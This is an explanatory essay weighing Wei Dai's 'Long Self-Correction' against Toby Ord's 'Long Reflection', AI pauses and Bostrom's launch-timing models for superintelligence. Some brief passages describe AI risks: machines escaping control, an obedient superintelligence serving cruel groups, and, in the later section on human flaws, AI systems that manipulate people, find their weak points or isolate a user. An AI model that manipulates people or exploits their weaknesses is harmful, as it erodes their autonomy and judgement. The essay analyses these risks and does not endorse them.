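# Whether human moral shortcomings or insufficient deliberation limit the safe development of powerful AI

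## The question and the ideas behind it

Several AI companies are trying to build systems that would outperform people at most mental work, and some of their own leaders warn of disaster if the work goes wrong. Writers on AI safety disagree about the obstacles to building these systems safely. Some think humanity mainly needs more time to think, while others think time would not be enough because people reason poorly about right and wrong, are drawn to status and power, and work within institutions that reward haste.

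In July 2026, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography and cryptocurrency systems, criticised two existing proposals in *The Long (Self-)Correction* (Dai, 2026). The better known is an AI pause, a halt to the training of the most advanced systems. Dai asked, "Pause until when, and for what purpose?" The purpose is presumably to make later AI safer, but he thinks the deeper problem is that people cannot yet be trusted to build powerful AI, to oversee it or to supply the values it should follow. The other proposal is the Long Reflection, in which the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill suggest that humanity, once safe from catastrophe, deliberate at length before making irreversible choices. Dai thinks this proposal implies that people mainly lack time to think. He proposed a Long Self-Correction instead, in which humanity would hold back from building powerful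 AI during a long process of repairing its own flaws, and the process might fail.

Both criticisms drew replies in the discussion under *The Long (Self-)Correction*. One reader defended the pause by saying that its advocates deliberately leave its purpose open, because they have many competing ideas for a lasting solution and all of them take time to carry out. Dai agreed that this made sense. Ord replied that he did not really see the two proposals as alternatives, since a Long Reflection would have to include much of the repair that Dai wants. The camps are therefore closer than their slogans make them seem, though they still disagree about what holds humanity back.

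The main answers are these:

- People could work out what to do with powerful technology if they stayed safe long enough to think it through.
- People are at present too poor at moral and strategic thinking, and too taken up with status and power, for thinking time alone to help.
- Many people already know what caution requires, but competition and weak institutions push them to act otherwise.
- AI systems could themselves help people to reason, forecast and negotiate better, perhaps soon enough to matter.

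Dai has doubts about the last of these. In *Could AI help solve philosophy*, from the research organisation Forethought, he and Forethought's Fin Moorhouse discussed whether the wisdom of the most advanced AIs will lag dangerously behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science.

### Powerful AI, pauses and lock-in

"Powerful AI" has a fairly definite meaning in this debate. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, uses the term in *The Adolescence of Technology* for a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, programming, engineering and writing. Superintelligence is a step beyond this, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. Three OpenAI leaders once described it as "dramatically more capable than even AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in every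 area), in a post that *Governance of superintelligence by OpenAI* summarises. Greenberg (2026), in *Could an international agreement protect us from dangerous AI?*, sets a still higher threshold of systems that could outperform all humans at every cognitive task.

The choice of term affects what humanity is being asked to give up. In his reply to Dai, Ord said he had always pictured the Long Reflection as coming before superintelligence, and that in a well-managed world people would meanwhile develop narrower and safer tools. He gave Wikipedia, theorem provers and the mathematics program Mathematica as examples. Humanity could therefore hold back superintelligence and still use a good deal of software, possibly including much of today's AI.

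Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims it is meant to pursue. Those aims may still be bad, so Dai does not think alignment would settle the problem. A system aligned with confused or vain people would carry out confused or vain plans. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman raise a further worry about control. In OpenAI's November 2026 essay *People must remain in control of the future*, they call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argue, as quoted in The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*, that even with perfect alignment, something "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control".

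People use "pause" to mean very different things. At a panel reported in *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in frontier training (the training of the most capable models). The technology entrepreneur Max Hodak objected that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", yet he wants the industry to slow down. His company has delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The Business Times reported that he also wants Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use their latest models to train new ones.

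Dai's question about purpose does have an answer in the case of Anthropic's delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Six weeks might plausibly advance this work on the AI and its surroundings, but nobody would expect it to make people better at moral philosophy. Ord, by contrast, would ideally give the Long Reflection thousands of years.

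Lock-in is the fixing of values or power arrangements so firmly that later generations cannot change them. In a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, MacAskill argued that fixing today's best guesses forever risks building in errors that nobody can yet see. One of Dai's readers pointed out, for example, that earlier civilisations would probably have locked in wives' obedience to their husbands if given the chance.

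The same reader compared a mistake that can be corrected with one that cannot. A school pupil who is sure she wants to be a doctor may train for ten years and discover in her first month on the ward that she hates the work, but she can still leave. A civilisation that is sure it wants happiness above all might send out machines to convert the whole universe into the kind of matter that feels the most pleasure. If that goal turned out to be wrong, nobody would be left to notice. Most human errors so far have been like the pupil's, and people have got by through trial and error. Powerful AI makes the question pressing because it could make irreversible errors possible, whether through a machine that escapes control or through a small group that uses obedient machines to decide everyone's future.

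Some conclude from this that humanity does not need to become wiser first. Another reader in the discussion under *The Long (Self-)Correction* argued that as long as mistakes stay small and slow enough to correct, any improvement people need will come by default. People would then only have to prevent the few mistakes that no one could undo. This is a good objection because preventing those mistakes is easier than changing human nature. But people would still have to recognise which steps are irreversible and refrain from taking them. Dai, answering Ord, feared that people would end the process early out of collective overconfidence. If he is right, human flaws would hinder this more modest plan too.

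The speed of AI progress adds to the pressure. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. He writes that over four years, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at the major AI companies. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he expects humanity to hold "almost unimaginable power" soon and thinks it is deeply unclear whether society is ready for it.

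### Three kinds of shortcoming

Writers in this debate use terms like "moral shortcoming" to cover more than selfishness or cruelty, and it helps to separate three problems that call for different remedies.

A competence shortcoming is being unable to work out what is right or wise, even when trying. For example, suppose a woman has to choose a care home for her father, who can no longer say what he wants. One would keep him safer, but the other would give him more freedom. She wants only what is best for him and thinks about it for weeks, but she still cannot tell which to choose.

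A person has a motivational shortcoming when they know what is right, or could know it, but don't want it enough to do it. For example, a man who has had four drinks at a wedding would stop a friend from driving in the same state, but he drives home himself because a taxi is expensive and he wants his car in the morning.

An institutional shortcoming is a set of rules and incentives that produces bad collective outcomes even when people mean well. Suppose every parent at a village school would prefer the children to walk, but each drives because the other parents' cars make the road dangerous. A rule closing the road to cars for half an hour each morning would help these parents much more than further thought would.

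Dai's list includes problems of competence, such as being bad at philosophy and long-term strategy, and problems of motivation, such as how much people want power and status. He mentions large-scale coordination, an institutional problem, only in an aside, because he meant the list for problems that seem hard to fix even with AI assistance or enhanced intelligence. One reader replied that poor coordination is the most important flaw, because without coordination humanity could neither contain the risks nor carry out a Long Self-Correction.

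All three belong in the discussion because each can lead to the same unsafe act. Suppose a company releases an AI system with a serious fault. Its engineers may have studied the test results honestly and misread them. Its managers may have understood the results but released the system anyway to get a bonus. Or everyone there may have preferred to wait, but released it because a rival was a month behind and would have released something worse. More time for testing might have prevented the engineers' mistake, but it would have done little to change the managers' decision, and the company with the rival could not have taken that time without outside help.

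These kinds of shortcoming also overlap. A manager who wants the launch will find it easier than he should to believe, perhaps sincerely, that the fault is minor. His desire to launch causes the error, but to outsiders it looks like a lack of competence. Competition can then keep such people in charge if boards promote executives who ship on time. The conduct of a company or government alone therefore seldom shows which kind of shortcoming caused it.

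### What it means for a factor to limit the outcome

A factor is the binding constraint on an outcome when improving it would improve the outcome while improving the others would not. Whether humanity has a binding constraint in this sense depends on how the factors combine. The example below illustrates this with invented scores.

Suppose that humanity scores 0.6 out of 1 for knowledge (how well it can work out what is wise) and 0.3 for conduct (how far it acts on what it knows). One possibility is that the lower score determines the result, just as a bakery with flour for sixty loaves and yeast for thirty can bake only thirty, even if more flour arrives. The result is then 0.3, and raising knowledge to 0.9 doesn't change it. If knowledge stays at 0.6, conduct is the binding constraint until it also reaches 0.6, after which further gains require more of both.

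The other possibility is that the factors multiply. If a vaccine reaches 60 per cent of a population and protects 30 per cent of the people it reaches, it protects 18 per cent of the whole. In this case better knowledge does help, since raising it from 0.6 to 0.9 lifts the result from 0.18 to 0.27. Raising conduct from 0.3 to 0.45 has the same effect, because each change increases one factor by half.

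| Knowledge | Conduct | Result if the weaker factor sets it | Result if the factors multiply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.27 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.27 |

The question of which factor limits us therefore has a single answer only if the weaker factor sets the result. If the factors multiply, both limit the result, and the useful question is which one people can improve more easily. Raising conduct, the lower score, by 0.1 would add 0.06 to the result, while raising knowledge by the same amount would add only 0.03. But if conduct is very hard to change and knowledge is easy, knowledge may still be the better one to work on.

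Ord's reply to Dai fits the multiplying rule well, because he endorses both reflecting more and repairing human flaws, and regards them as parts of one process. The claim that extra thinking time is worthless until people change their motives is much stronger, and it needs evidence that humanity resembles the bakery.

Both rules treat knowledge and conduct as separate, but one may affect the other. People who come to understand a danger may begin to care about it and so behave better. Knowledge can also serve a bad motive. A clever official can invent a better excuse than a dull one, so improving his reasoning might make the result worse, which neither rule allows for.

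### What would tell the views apart

The views lead to different predictions about what people do when one condition changes and the others stay as they were.

If people mainly lack the chance to reflect, those given more time to consider a moral question should reach better judgements and act on them. If they lack competence of the kind Dai describes, many will make the same mistake again and defend it at greater length. Extra knowledge, including advice from an AI system, should help people who were honestly unsure, but make little difference to people who already knew what was right, like the man at the wedding. If incentives are the main problem, the same people with the same beliefs should behave better as soon as the rules or rewards change. If they go back to their old conduct whenever enforcement lapses, that would suggest their motives had not changed.

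Real events rarely change one condition at a time. A pause that bound every AI company would give researchers time and also remove the fear of losing to a rival, so safer conduct afterwards would equally support the view that reflection helps and the view that competition does harm. A company that delays alone gains time while its rivals keep working. The Business Times reported that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. How long such a company keeps delaying is better evidence of the strength of competition than of the value of reflection.

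It is also hard to say what counts as a better judgement when people dispute the moral question itself. A partial solution is to compare what people do with what they themselves say is right. A gap between the two suggests a problem with motives or incentives, whichever moral theory is true. If the gap closes when only the incentives change, that supports the institutional explanation. This method cannot detect moral errors that people sincerely believe and act on, as in the case of slaveholders who saw nothing wrong with slavery.

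The same problem appears on a larger scale in history. Dai bases his main hope on humans having "seemingly, mysteriously" made progress over a very long time. One of his readers credited changed incentives, arguing that machines made slavery less useful to the rich and cameras made it advantageous to behave decently in public. If changed incentives do explain most of the progress, further centuries of reflection would bring little more unless incentives kept changing in the right direction.

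## The case that humanity needs more time to reflect

The best-known case for giving humanity time to think is in Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), which describes three stages. In the first, humanity reaches existential security, a state in which the risk of permanently losing its potential is low and stays low. In the second, the Long Reflection, people work out what is really of value. The third begins only once they have a good answer, which they then act on, for example by settling other star systems.

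Supporters have differed widely on how long the middle stage might last. Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, quotes a summary that attributes "centuries (or more)" to Ord, "thousands or millions of years" to Dai, perhaps tens of thousands of years to Hilary Greaves and colleagues, and perhaps a million years to MacAskill.

Security has to come first because the longer humanity spends reflecting, the more likely a disaster becomes along the way. Ord (2020), in *We Have the Power to Destroy Ourselves Without the Wisdom to Ensure That We Don't*, put the risk to humanity's future in this century at about one in six. If the risk stayed there, humanity would have only a 16 per cent chance of getting through ten centuries of reflection. In *The Precipice* (2020), a Future of Life Institute podcast interview about his book, Ord said that natural risks such as asteroids and supervolcanoes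 must total less than about one in 1,000 per century, since humanity has already survived some 2,000 centuries of them. If people could reduce the total risk to one in 1,000 per century, humanity's chance of getting through ten centuries would be about 99 per cent.

Besides extinction, the dangers Ord has in mind include an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a worldwide tyranny that uses surveillance to keep itself in power forever. Existential security therefore requires preserving political freedom as well as keeping technology safe.

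### What people would do during the reflection

Ord explained the proposal further in July 2026, in the discussion under *The Long (Self-)Correction*. He does not want a formal structure for the thinking. Philosophy made progress over the last three thousand years without one, he says, and trying to design the process could make getting stuck more likely. He would also include science, because people need to know what is physically achievable and what they would give up by taking each route before they choose one.

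People would have to agree on what to postpone. Ord's examples are superintelligence and the spread of humanity through the galaxy. They would put off each such step until they were sure the risk was low or unavoidable, or until they had found a safer version. They could then take any step they judged worthwhile without waiting for the whole reflection to end. A new vaccine or a faster train could go ahead much as it does now, but a fleet of self-copying probes would have to wait because nobody could recall them after launch.

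This is more ambitious than the advice Ord gave in 2020. He told the Future of Life Institute that he did not recommend trying to slow technology down, because if one country held off, others might run ahead, and the few people who worried about the long term would mostly annoy those they wanted to persuade. He preferred to improve humanity's wisdom, both in individuals and through institutions that help countries act together. The two positions can fit together, since his 2026 comments describe what humanity would do in "an ideally managed world", while his 2020 advice was about where a small group should spend its effort in a badly coordinated one. But the Long Reflection then depends on making a good deal of progress in coordination first.

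### The argument for waiting

The case for the Long Reflection has four premises: people still know little about what is good, open debate has improved what they know, some of the coming choices are irreversible, and people would lose far less by waiting than by getting those choices wrong.

*The Precipice* says that "the study of the positive" is at a much earlier stage than the study of what to avoid. Most people can agree that famine and torture are bad, which is enough to guide a good deal of present-day policy but would be little help in deciding what to do with a galaxy. *For A Deep Reflection*, an essay in favour of a similar period of reflection, asks whether past societies would have done terrible things if they had settled space without such a period. They surely would have, and some would have taken slavery with them. This is a strong reason to suspect that people today are also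 making serious moral mistakes, but a weaker reason to expect that reflection will find them, since many past societies had clever people who thought hard about ethics and defended slavery.

Ord's optimism comes mainly from history. In his comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, he says that the "very messy process" of moral improvement through philosophy, politics, civil society and religion has brought dramatic gains over thousands of years, even though very few people had the freedom to think about such things and those few often had no contact with each other. He thinks that if people can remove the traps that might stop the process, and give it long enough, "we should get there". A later section covers whether the historical record supports this much confidence.

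Ord seems to have been less hopeful in 2020. Following the astronomer Carl Sagan, he wrote that humanity's power had grown exponentially while its wisdom, by which he meant the ability to make good decisions about humanity's future, had grown "only falteringly, if at all". A typical species lasts a million years and humanity is about 200,000 years old, so he compared it to an adolescent who takes risks while thinking only of the next few hours. Moral ideas may well have improved a lot while collective prudence hardly improved at all. But a Long Reflection would require both the moral insight to find the answer and the prudence to wait for it.

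The premise about irreversible choices is easier to defend. MacAskill's warning against making today's best guesses permanent applies to more than AI. Ord told the Future of Life Institute that people may one day have to decide whether to remain *Homo sapiens*, let evolution continue, change themselves through genetic engineering or give way to digital successors. He hopes they will choose slowly and deliberately. If they chose badly, the people best placed to object might never exist, because the successors would have different minds and perhaps no wish to go back.

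How much humanity would lose by waiting depends on how long the future could be. Ord says he has calculated an upper bound of millions of years on how long humanity can wait before it starts "losing appreciable fractions of the future". Stars burn out and the expansion of the universe carries distant galaxies out of reach, but these losses build up very slowly. Even if humanity never left Earth, the planet would remain habitable for roughly 500 million to a billion years, by Ord's estimate. Taking the lower figure, a reflection of a thousand years would use up two millionths of the time available, and one of a million years would use up 0.2 per cent.

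If the million-year wait raised the chance of a good future by one percentage point, the benefit would be about five times the loss from waiting. This calculation assumes that the value of the future grows with its length and that people born in the distant future count as much as anyone living now. Most of the argument about delay depends on the second assumption.

### Viatopia

MacAskill has since proposed a related goal called viatopia, a state of society from which a good future is very likely, whatever form that future takes. People can try to bring about a viatopia without knowing what the best future would look like, just as a town council that cannot decide whether a plot of land should become a school, a park or housing can still clean the soil, lay water pipes and refuse to sell the land.

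One reader of *The Long (Self-)Correction* described a viatopia as a world that will almost certainly carry out a long correction and then bring about the future it wants. Dai replied that MacAskill presents viatopia as a generalisation of the Long Reflection but explicitly places it after superintelligence. Ord thinks that MacAskill, like him, originally pictured the Long Reflection happening earlier than that.

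The order determines which problem humanity has to solve first. To reach a viatopia after superintelligence, people must build the most dangerous machine in history while they are still as confused about ethics as they are now, and survive it with their options open. In return, they get its help with the thinking. *For A Deep Reflection* takes this route, in the hope that careful planning with a superintelligence would lead people to valuable actions that are not obvious to anyone today. Ord's route postpones the risk of getting to superintelligence, which he says "doesn't have to be borne" because people could use narrower tools in the meantime. But they would have to hold back a technology that many powerful groups want, and do so for longer than any state has lasted.

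Someone who thinks that researchers will soon solve alignment and that nobody can stop the race has good reason to prefer MacAskill's order. Ord's makes more sense to someone who thinks that alignment is very hard and that governments could cooperate if they were frightened enough.

### Who would enforce the wait?

Hanson, an economist, calls the Long Reflection "a spectacularly bad idea". His main objection is that someone would have to enforce it. The world would need, for centuries, a central power able to intervene anywhere to stop any ambitious group from taking a forbidden step. Such a power could itself become the disaster people were trying to avoid, and it would stifle change in the meantime.

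Ord considers this a straw man, saying that neither he nor MacAskill has ever proposed banning all new technologies and choices until someone proves them safe or until the reflection is over. His reply fairly answers the charge of stifling change, since a world without superintelligence or starships could still change a great deal. It does less to answer the worry about enforcement, because even a ban on one technology has to hold everywhere. If the chance of a serious breach were one in a thousand each year, the ban would more likely than not fail within a thousand years.

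The philosopher Nick Bostrom has similar fears about shorter pauses. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he warns that a strong apparatus for enforcing a pause could push the world toward totalitarianism. He adds that hardware and algorithms might keep improving during a pause until people could run dangerous systems on ordinary consumer machines. Enforcement would then have to reach into private homes, which is close to the surveillance state that Ord lists among the possible catastrophes.

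There may be other ways to control competition. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi discusses futures that almost nobody would have chosen but that competition produces, as he thinks it produced the rise of agriculture. A world government could in principle prevent such a future, but so could strong coordination among many states, or a strong advantage for defence over attack, since groups that can easily protect themselves have less need to keep up with their rivals. Hanson's argument therefore does not show that a Long Reflection needs a single ruler. But Assadi finds it hard to see how humanity could avoid such a future without at least one of these three conditions, and none of them has yet lasted worldwide for even a century.

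A related objection is that existential security might require an irreversible choice. *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* gives the example of nuclear war. Permanently removing that risk might require a global government, or one dominant state with a monopoly on nuclear weapons. Yet people are supposed to put off such decisions until they have reflected.

Ord's reply to Dai partly addresses this difficulty. He compares his plan to putting out the current fires and building good fire defences before reflecting, and he admits that this strict order is a simplification. He expects any traps during the reflection to move slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. On this view, countries could begin with arrangements they can undo, such as treaties with inspections and a renewal date, and put off permanent ones. However, a treaty that is easy to leave protects people less well.

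Some of Hanson's critics think the real disagreement is about values. A contributor to the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* argued that Hanson does not strongly want the distant future to be good by present human standards. His book *The Age of Em* describes an economy run by emulated human brains. In this contributor's view, that economy would contain very little of what people value now, yet Hanson does not seem to find it undesirable. This may explain why he sees so little benefit in a pause for thought. But an overly powerful enforcer would still be a danger, one that should worry people who care about present values at least as much as it worries Hanson.

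### Would it be a great stagnation?

Other critics worry that a society that waits for centuries will stop growing. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* examines a version of the long reflection in which societies try different ways of living and people move to those they prefer. If many people leave one society for another, that is some evidence that life is better in the second. But this version does not count having more children or a faster-growing economy in a society's favor, and it forbids settling other star systems. The essay concedes that economic growth may not be strictly prohibited, but argues that the ban on settlement must eventually limit the resources people can use.

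The point about resources is correct. An economy that grew by 2 per cent a year for a thousand years would end up about 400 million times its original size, and one planet could not supply proportionally more material. Settling the galaxy would not sustain such growth for long either, because ships can only travel so fast while the economy keeps doubling. Material growth would eventually have to slow, and the Long Reflection would make this happen sooner. People could still improve their medicine, art and knowledge, and Ord regards scientific research as part of the reflection.

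Competition may have driven the moral improvement that Ord relies on. Societies that treated people better may have prospered, attracted migrants and been copied by their neighbours. If the Long Reflection removed too much of this competitive pressure, it might slow the improvement it is supposed to protect. Freedom to move between societies would preserve some of that pressure, so a patchwork of different societies seems a better setting for the reflection than one calm and uniform world.

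### The cost to people now alive

Ord claims that humanity would lose little by waiting, but he is considering humanity as a whole over millions of years. The individuals who have to wait may see it differently. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might lead to cures for all diseases and treatments that reverse ageing. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation on a patient with severe heart disease, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. If the patient waits, a more skilful surgeon may become available, but she may also die before then.

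His simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left to live without it, and that with it, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, the expected remaining life is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years if *x* is below about 97 per cent.

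Developers can also wait for safety research to reduce the risk. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* describes a case where the risk of catastrophe starts at 50 per cent and safety work cuts it by a tenth of its remaining value each year. The best launch date is then 9.4 years away. The other figures below use the same assumptions.

| Wait before launch | Risk of catastrophe at launch | Share of people now alive who live to see it | Their average remaining life |
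|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% | 700 years |
| 9.4 years | 19% | 79% | 910 years |
| 30 years | 2% | 47% | 668 years |
| 1,000 years | almost 0% | almost 0% | 40 years |

Waiting is worthwhile at first, because the first year lowers the risk by five percentage points. After 9.4 years, another year would lower it by only about two points. During that year about 2.5 per cent of the people still alive would die, and roughly four in five of them would otherwise have survived the launch and gained a very long life. The gain and the loss are then equal, so waiting longer is no longer worthwhile. After 30 years the launch is nearly safe, but so many people have died that those now alive would on average have done better with an immediate launch at 50 per cent risk. For them, waiting a thousand years is no better than never building superintelligence.

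The best wait varies with the assumptions, but in most of Bostrom's cases it is short. If safety work halved the risk each year, the best wait would be 3.9 years. If the risk fell by only 1 per cent a year, people would do best to launch at once, because they would gain too little by waiting. Discounting future benefits by 3 per cent a year lengthens the 9.4-year wait to 11.3 years. However, combining this discounting with a very high risk and very slow safety progress produces waits of centuries.

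Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He sums up the practical implication as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should move quickly towards the capability, then be ready to pause briefly before using it widely. This is nearly the opposite of Ord's plan, although Bostrom stresses his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

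Bostrom's models count only the interests of people who already exist, and he leaves future generations for later work. As he notes, he showed in 2003 that even very long delays can be best if they reduce existential risk and future people count too. His result and Ord's are therefore compatible. A thousand-year delay is a tiny loss if everyone who might ever live counts equally, but if only people now alive count, they lose almost everything they could have gained. Few people hold either view in its pure form. Most care about their grandchildren, and many would be sorry for humanity to end even if everyone alive today died peacefully.

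Bostrom's models also leave out the danger that the Long Reflection is mainly meant to prevent, which is fixing mistaken values forever. He assumes that a launch either kills everyone or leads to a life worth living, and in his main cases that life is at least as good as life today. A launch that fixed mistaken values while everyone stayed healthy would therefore count as a success. He could add moral error to the risk of catastrophe, but a longer wait would still not necessarily be better for people now alive. Moral understanding may take centuries to improve, and in his simplest model slow progress is usually a reason to launch early.

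A better reply is that Ord's narrower tools could lead to good treatments for ageing, in which case fewer people would die while humanity waited. Bostrom accepts this reasoning. He thinks it might make sense to wait, for example, 50 years before launching superintelligence if people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90 per cent within five years without it. Their risk of dying during those 50 years would equal the risk they now run in less than ten. But he doubts that medicine will move so quickly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach billions of people. Even a 50-year wait would be far shorter than the thousands of years Ord considers.

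Some people who might benefit from an early launch would still rather wait. In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström, who is 58, writes that he worries about being killed in an AI catastrophe before he reaches 65, and calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Older people should generally want an earlier launch than younger ones, on Bostrom's account. But a person who thinks that the risk is high and that research is reducing it fast enough can want to wait for purely selfish reasons. After a decade or two, those reasons would no longer apply to most people now alive. Reflection lasting centuries would depend on how much each generation cared about later ones, and more time to think might not make people care more.

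## The case that human flaws must be corrected first

If more time to think does not change what people care about, humanity could wait a long time and still make the mistakes it would have made at the start. Dai was worried about this well before he proposed the Long Self-Correction. In two posts from December 2018, *Three AI Safety Related Ideas* and *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety*, he argued that people have many of the same safety problems as the machines they build.

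### Safety problems in people

A machine-learning system learns from examples and often fails on cases that differ from them. A program that has learned to recognise cows from photographs of meadows may miss a cow on a beach. People can also fool such programs on purpose. For example, they can alter a picture of a bus too slightly for a human to notice and make the program label it an ostrich.

Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be sturdier. Evolution and upbringing shaped people's moral reactions in a narrow range of circumstances, and nobody has tested those reactions on minds that can be copied or on people with almost unlimited power. He had once compared human moral failures to software bugs that show up in rare cases, but the comparison with machine learning persuaded him that people may behave sensibly in only a small range of possible situations and badly in almost all others.

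An AI system that does what its operator intends does not improve the operator's morals, and it may make them worse even when it is meant to help. Suppose a widower asks an AI system for company in the evenings. It is such good company that within a year he has stopped seeing his friends and no longer misses them. The system has obeyed him and never lied to him, but his desires have changed in a way he would have regretted a year earlier.

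Dai described several ways in which an aligned AI could corrupt people by accident. It could give them power faster than they could develop morally, or offer pleasures that some part of them could not resist. In trying to find out what they would like best, it might in effect search for their weak points. It might also sincerely produce a moral argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive.

Other people's AI systems could do the same on purpose, and Dai thinks attackers would have the advantage. An attacker can easily measure success by checking whether the target votes or pays as intended. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, which nobody knows how to do reliably. People could refuse all outside messages, but they would also miss arguments that might improve them. Someone already certain of a few simple values would lose little by refusing, so dogmatic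 people would be safer in such a contest than thoughtful people.

One AI safety researcher replied that the analogy was weaker than it looked. People can reason explicitly, and their reasoning has worked well in conditions very unlike those in which they evolved, whereas programs misread altered pictures that closely resemble their training examples. Dai granted that careful reasoning might reach the right answer, given enough time and friendly company. But it can go wrong for a long time first, and he suggested cults and Nazism as cases where some people exploited the weaknesses of others. The researcher's point is strongest for subjects like physics, where experiments expose bad reasoning. Moral reasoning has no equally clear test, so its record in new conditions is harder to judge.

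Another researcher accepted most of Dai's claim but disagreed mildly about priorities. He preferred to work on making AI do what its operators intend, because he was well placed to do so. He expected AI systems to eventually do most of the work on helping people deliberate, but acknowledged that a lot of damage could happen before then.

### Morality as a status game

Dai's *Morality is Scary* (December 2021) turned from unfamiliar situations to ordinary motives. Dai thought many alignment researchers pictured people as aware of their moral confusion and willing to reason their way out of it, which in his view describes only moral philosophers and a few others. Most people, he argued, adopt the morality that earns respect in their group, and groups have often respected people for cruelty. He wrote that part of him was more afraid of many futures in which researchers had solved alignment than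 of a future in which a machine simply wiped out biological life. An obedient superintelligence could serve a group that wanted to punish its enemies forever.

One commenter disputed Dai's distinction, arguing that nearly everyone's morality is something like a status game and that moral philosophers merely belong to a tribe that awards status differently. Dai has admitted something similar about his own circle, where people gain status by showing that others have not been careful or sceptical enough. If so, the important difference between communities may be what they reward. That diagnosis is more hopeful, because a community can change what it rewards without removing anyone's desire for respect.

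Another commenter suggested that an aligned AI could build each person a private utopia, as isolated from everyone else's as they wished. That would protect people from one another's moral crusades. But it would not satisfy people who want status, because they need others to rank above. It would also require whoever controlled the AI to give strangers their own worlds.

Some readers distrust the whole idea, and one complained in another discussion that writers on LessWrong use "status" as a magic word that can explain anything. The complaint is fair when someone uses the idea only after the event. They can say that a generous donor wanted admiration or, if he gave in secret, that he wanted to admire himself. The theory is useful only if it makes predictions that could turn out false, such as that people will give less when nobody can find out.

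### The eight flaws

*The Long (Self-)Correction* (Dai, 2026) combines the two lines of thought in a list of eight human flaws. The table sorts them into the kinds of shortcoming introduced earlier.

| Flaw | Main kind of shortcoming |
|---|---|
| Having no workable moral framework | Competence |
| Being bad at philosophy and long-term strategy | Competence |
| Not realising how incompetent we are at both | Competence |
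| Treating morality as a status game that discourages careful thought | Motivational |
| Wanting power and status, which people can gain only at others' expense | Motivational |
| Being easy to manipulate | Both |
| Not understanding what philosophy is | Competence |
| Underestimating human flaws and so trusting partial solutions | Competence |

The lack of a moral framework is a familiar problem in philosophy. In consequentialism, an act's results determine whether it is right, which seems to allow a surgeon to kill one healthy patient whose organs would save five others. Deontology is based on duties and prohibitions, and its strictest versions forbid lying to a murderer about where his victim is hiding. In virtue ethics, the right act is what a person of good character would do, which gives little guidance when such people disagree. Dai thinks all three theories have serious problems.

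He also thinks that people are bad at the philosophy and long-term strategy needed to find something better, partly because both give poor feedback. A strategist whose plan takes fifty years may not live to see that it failed. People also don't know how to get better at philosophy, because nobody understands very well what it is or how it makes progress.

Dai fears that AI won't remedy problems like these, because it will speed up some kinds of thinking much more than others and philosophy will be among those left behind. He once illustrated the danger with an imaginary aligned AI that was superb at designing nuclear weapons and only slightly better than people at everything else. If several countries had it, the world would become more dangerous even though every copy did as its users asked. Dai thinks humanity needs a breakthrough in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how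 it makes progress, to repair the philosophical flaws. He thinks the result would have to be so convincing that everyone ended up agreeing with it.

Overconfidence is hard to fix because overconfident people see no need for help. Dai's examples are FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had promised to give his fortune to good causes, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in its early years, when it hoped to build a safe superintelligence itself. He thinks both tried to do as much good as possible while taking their own philosophical and strategic competence for granted. Overconfidence also leads people to trust partial solutions, such as making AI obedient, restricting it to the role of a tool or making sure the right people win the race to build it.

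An AI adviser could point out such mistakes, but only to people who asked and were willing to listen. It would help less with what Dai calls "illegible problems", which Forethought describes as crucially important issues that hardly anyone has noticed. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a collection of his brief posts, Dai worries that even a movement devoted to addressing human flaws would attract people whose income and standing depended on believing they had good solutions.

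The desire for status is a different sort of problem, because better information does not remove it. Even if AI made every family on a street richer, only one could be the richest. Dai is surprised that people who discuss AI safety so seldom mention this motive. He suggests that talking about status usually lowers a person's own, since nobody likes to admit to holding a moral view in order to look good. He thinks this obstacle may be unfixable despite any advances in technology or philosophy.

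Susceptibility to manipulation can be both a moral shortcoming and a failure of deliberation. A person may fail to see what is wrong with an argument, or may not look hard because the argument is flattering. Dai mentions sycophancy, hero worship and infatuation, along with two philosophies he considers plausible-sounding but wrong, Ayn Rand's Objectivism and the Marxist doctrine of dialectical materialism. AI may make this flaw more dangerous. Dai thinks a defence against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, which could take at least several decades, judging by progress in comparable fields.

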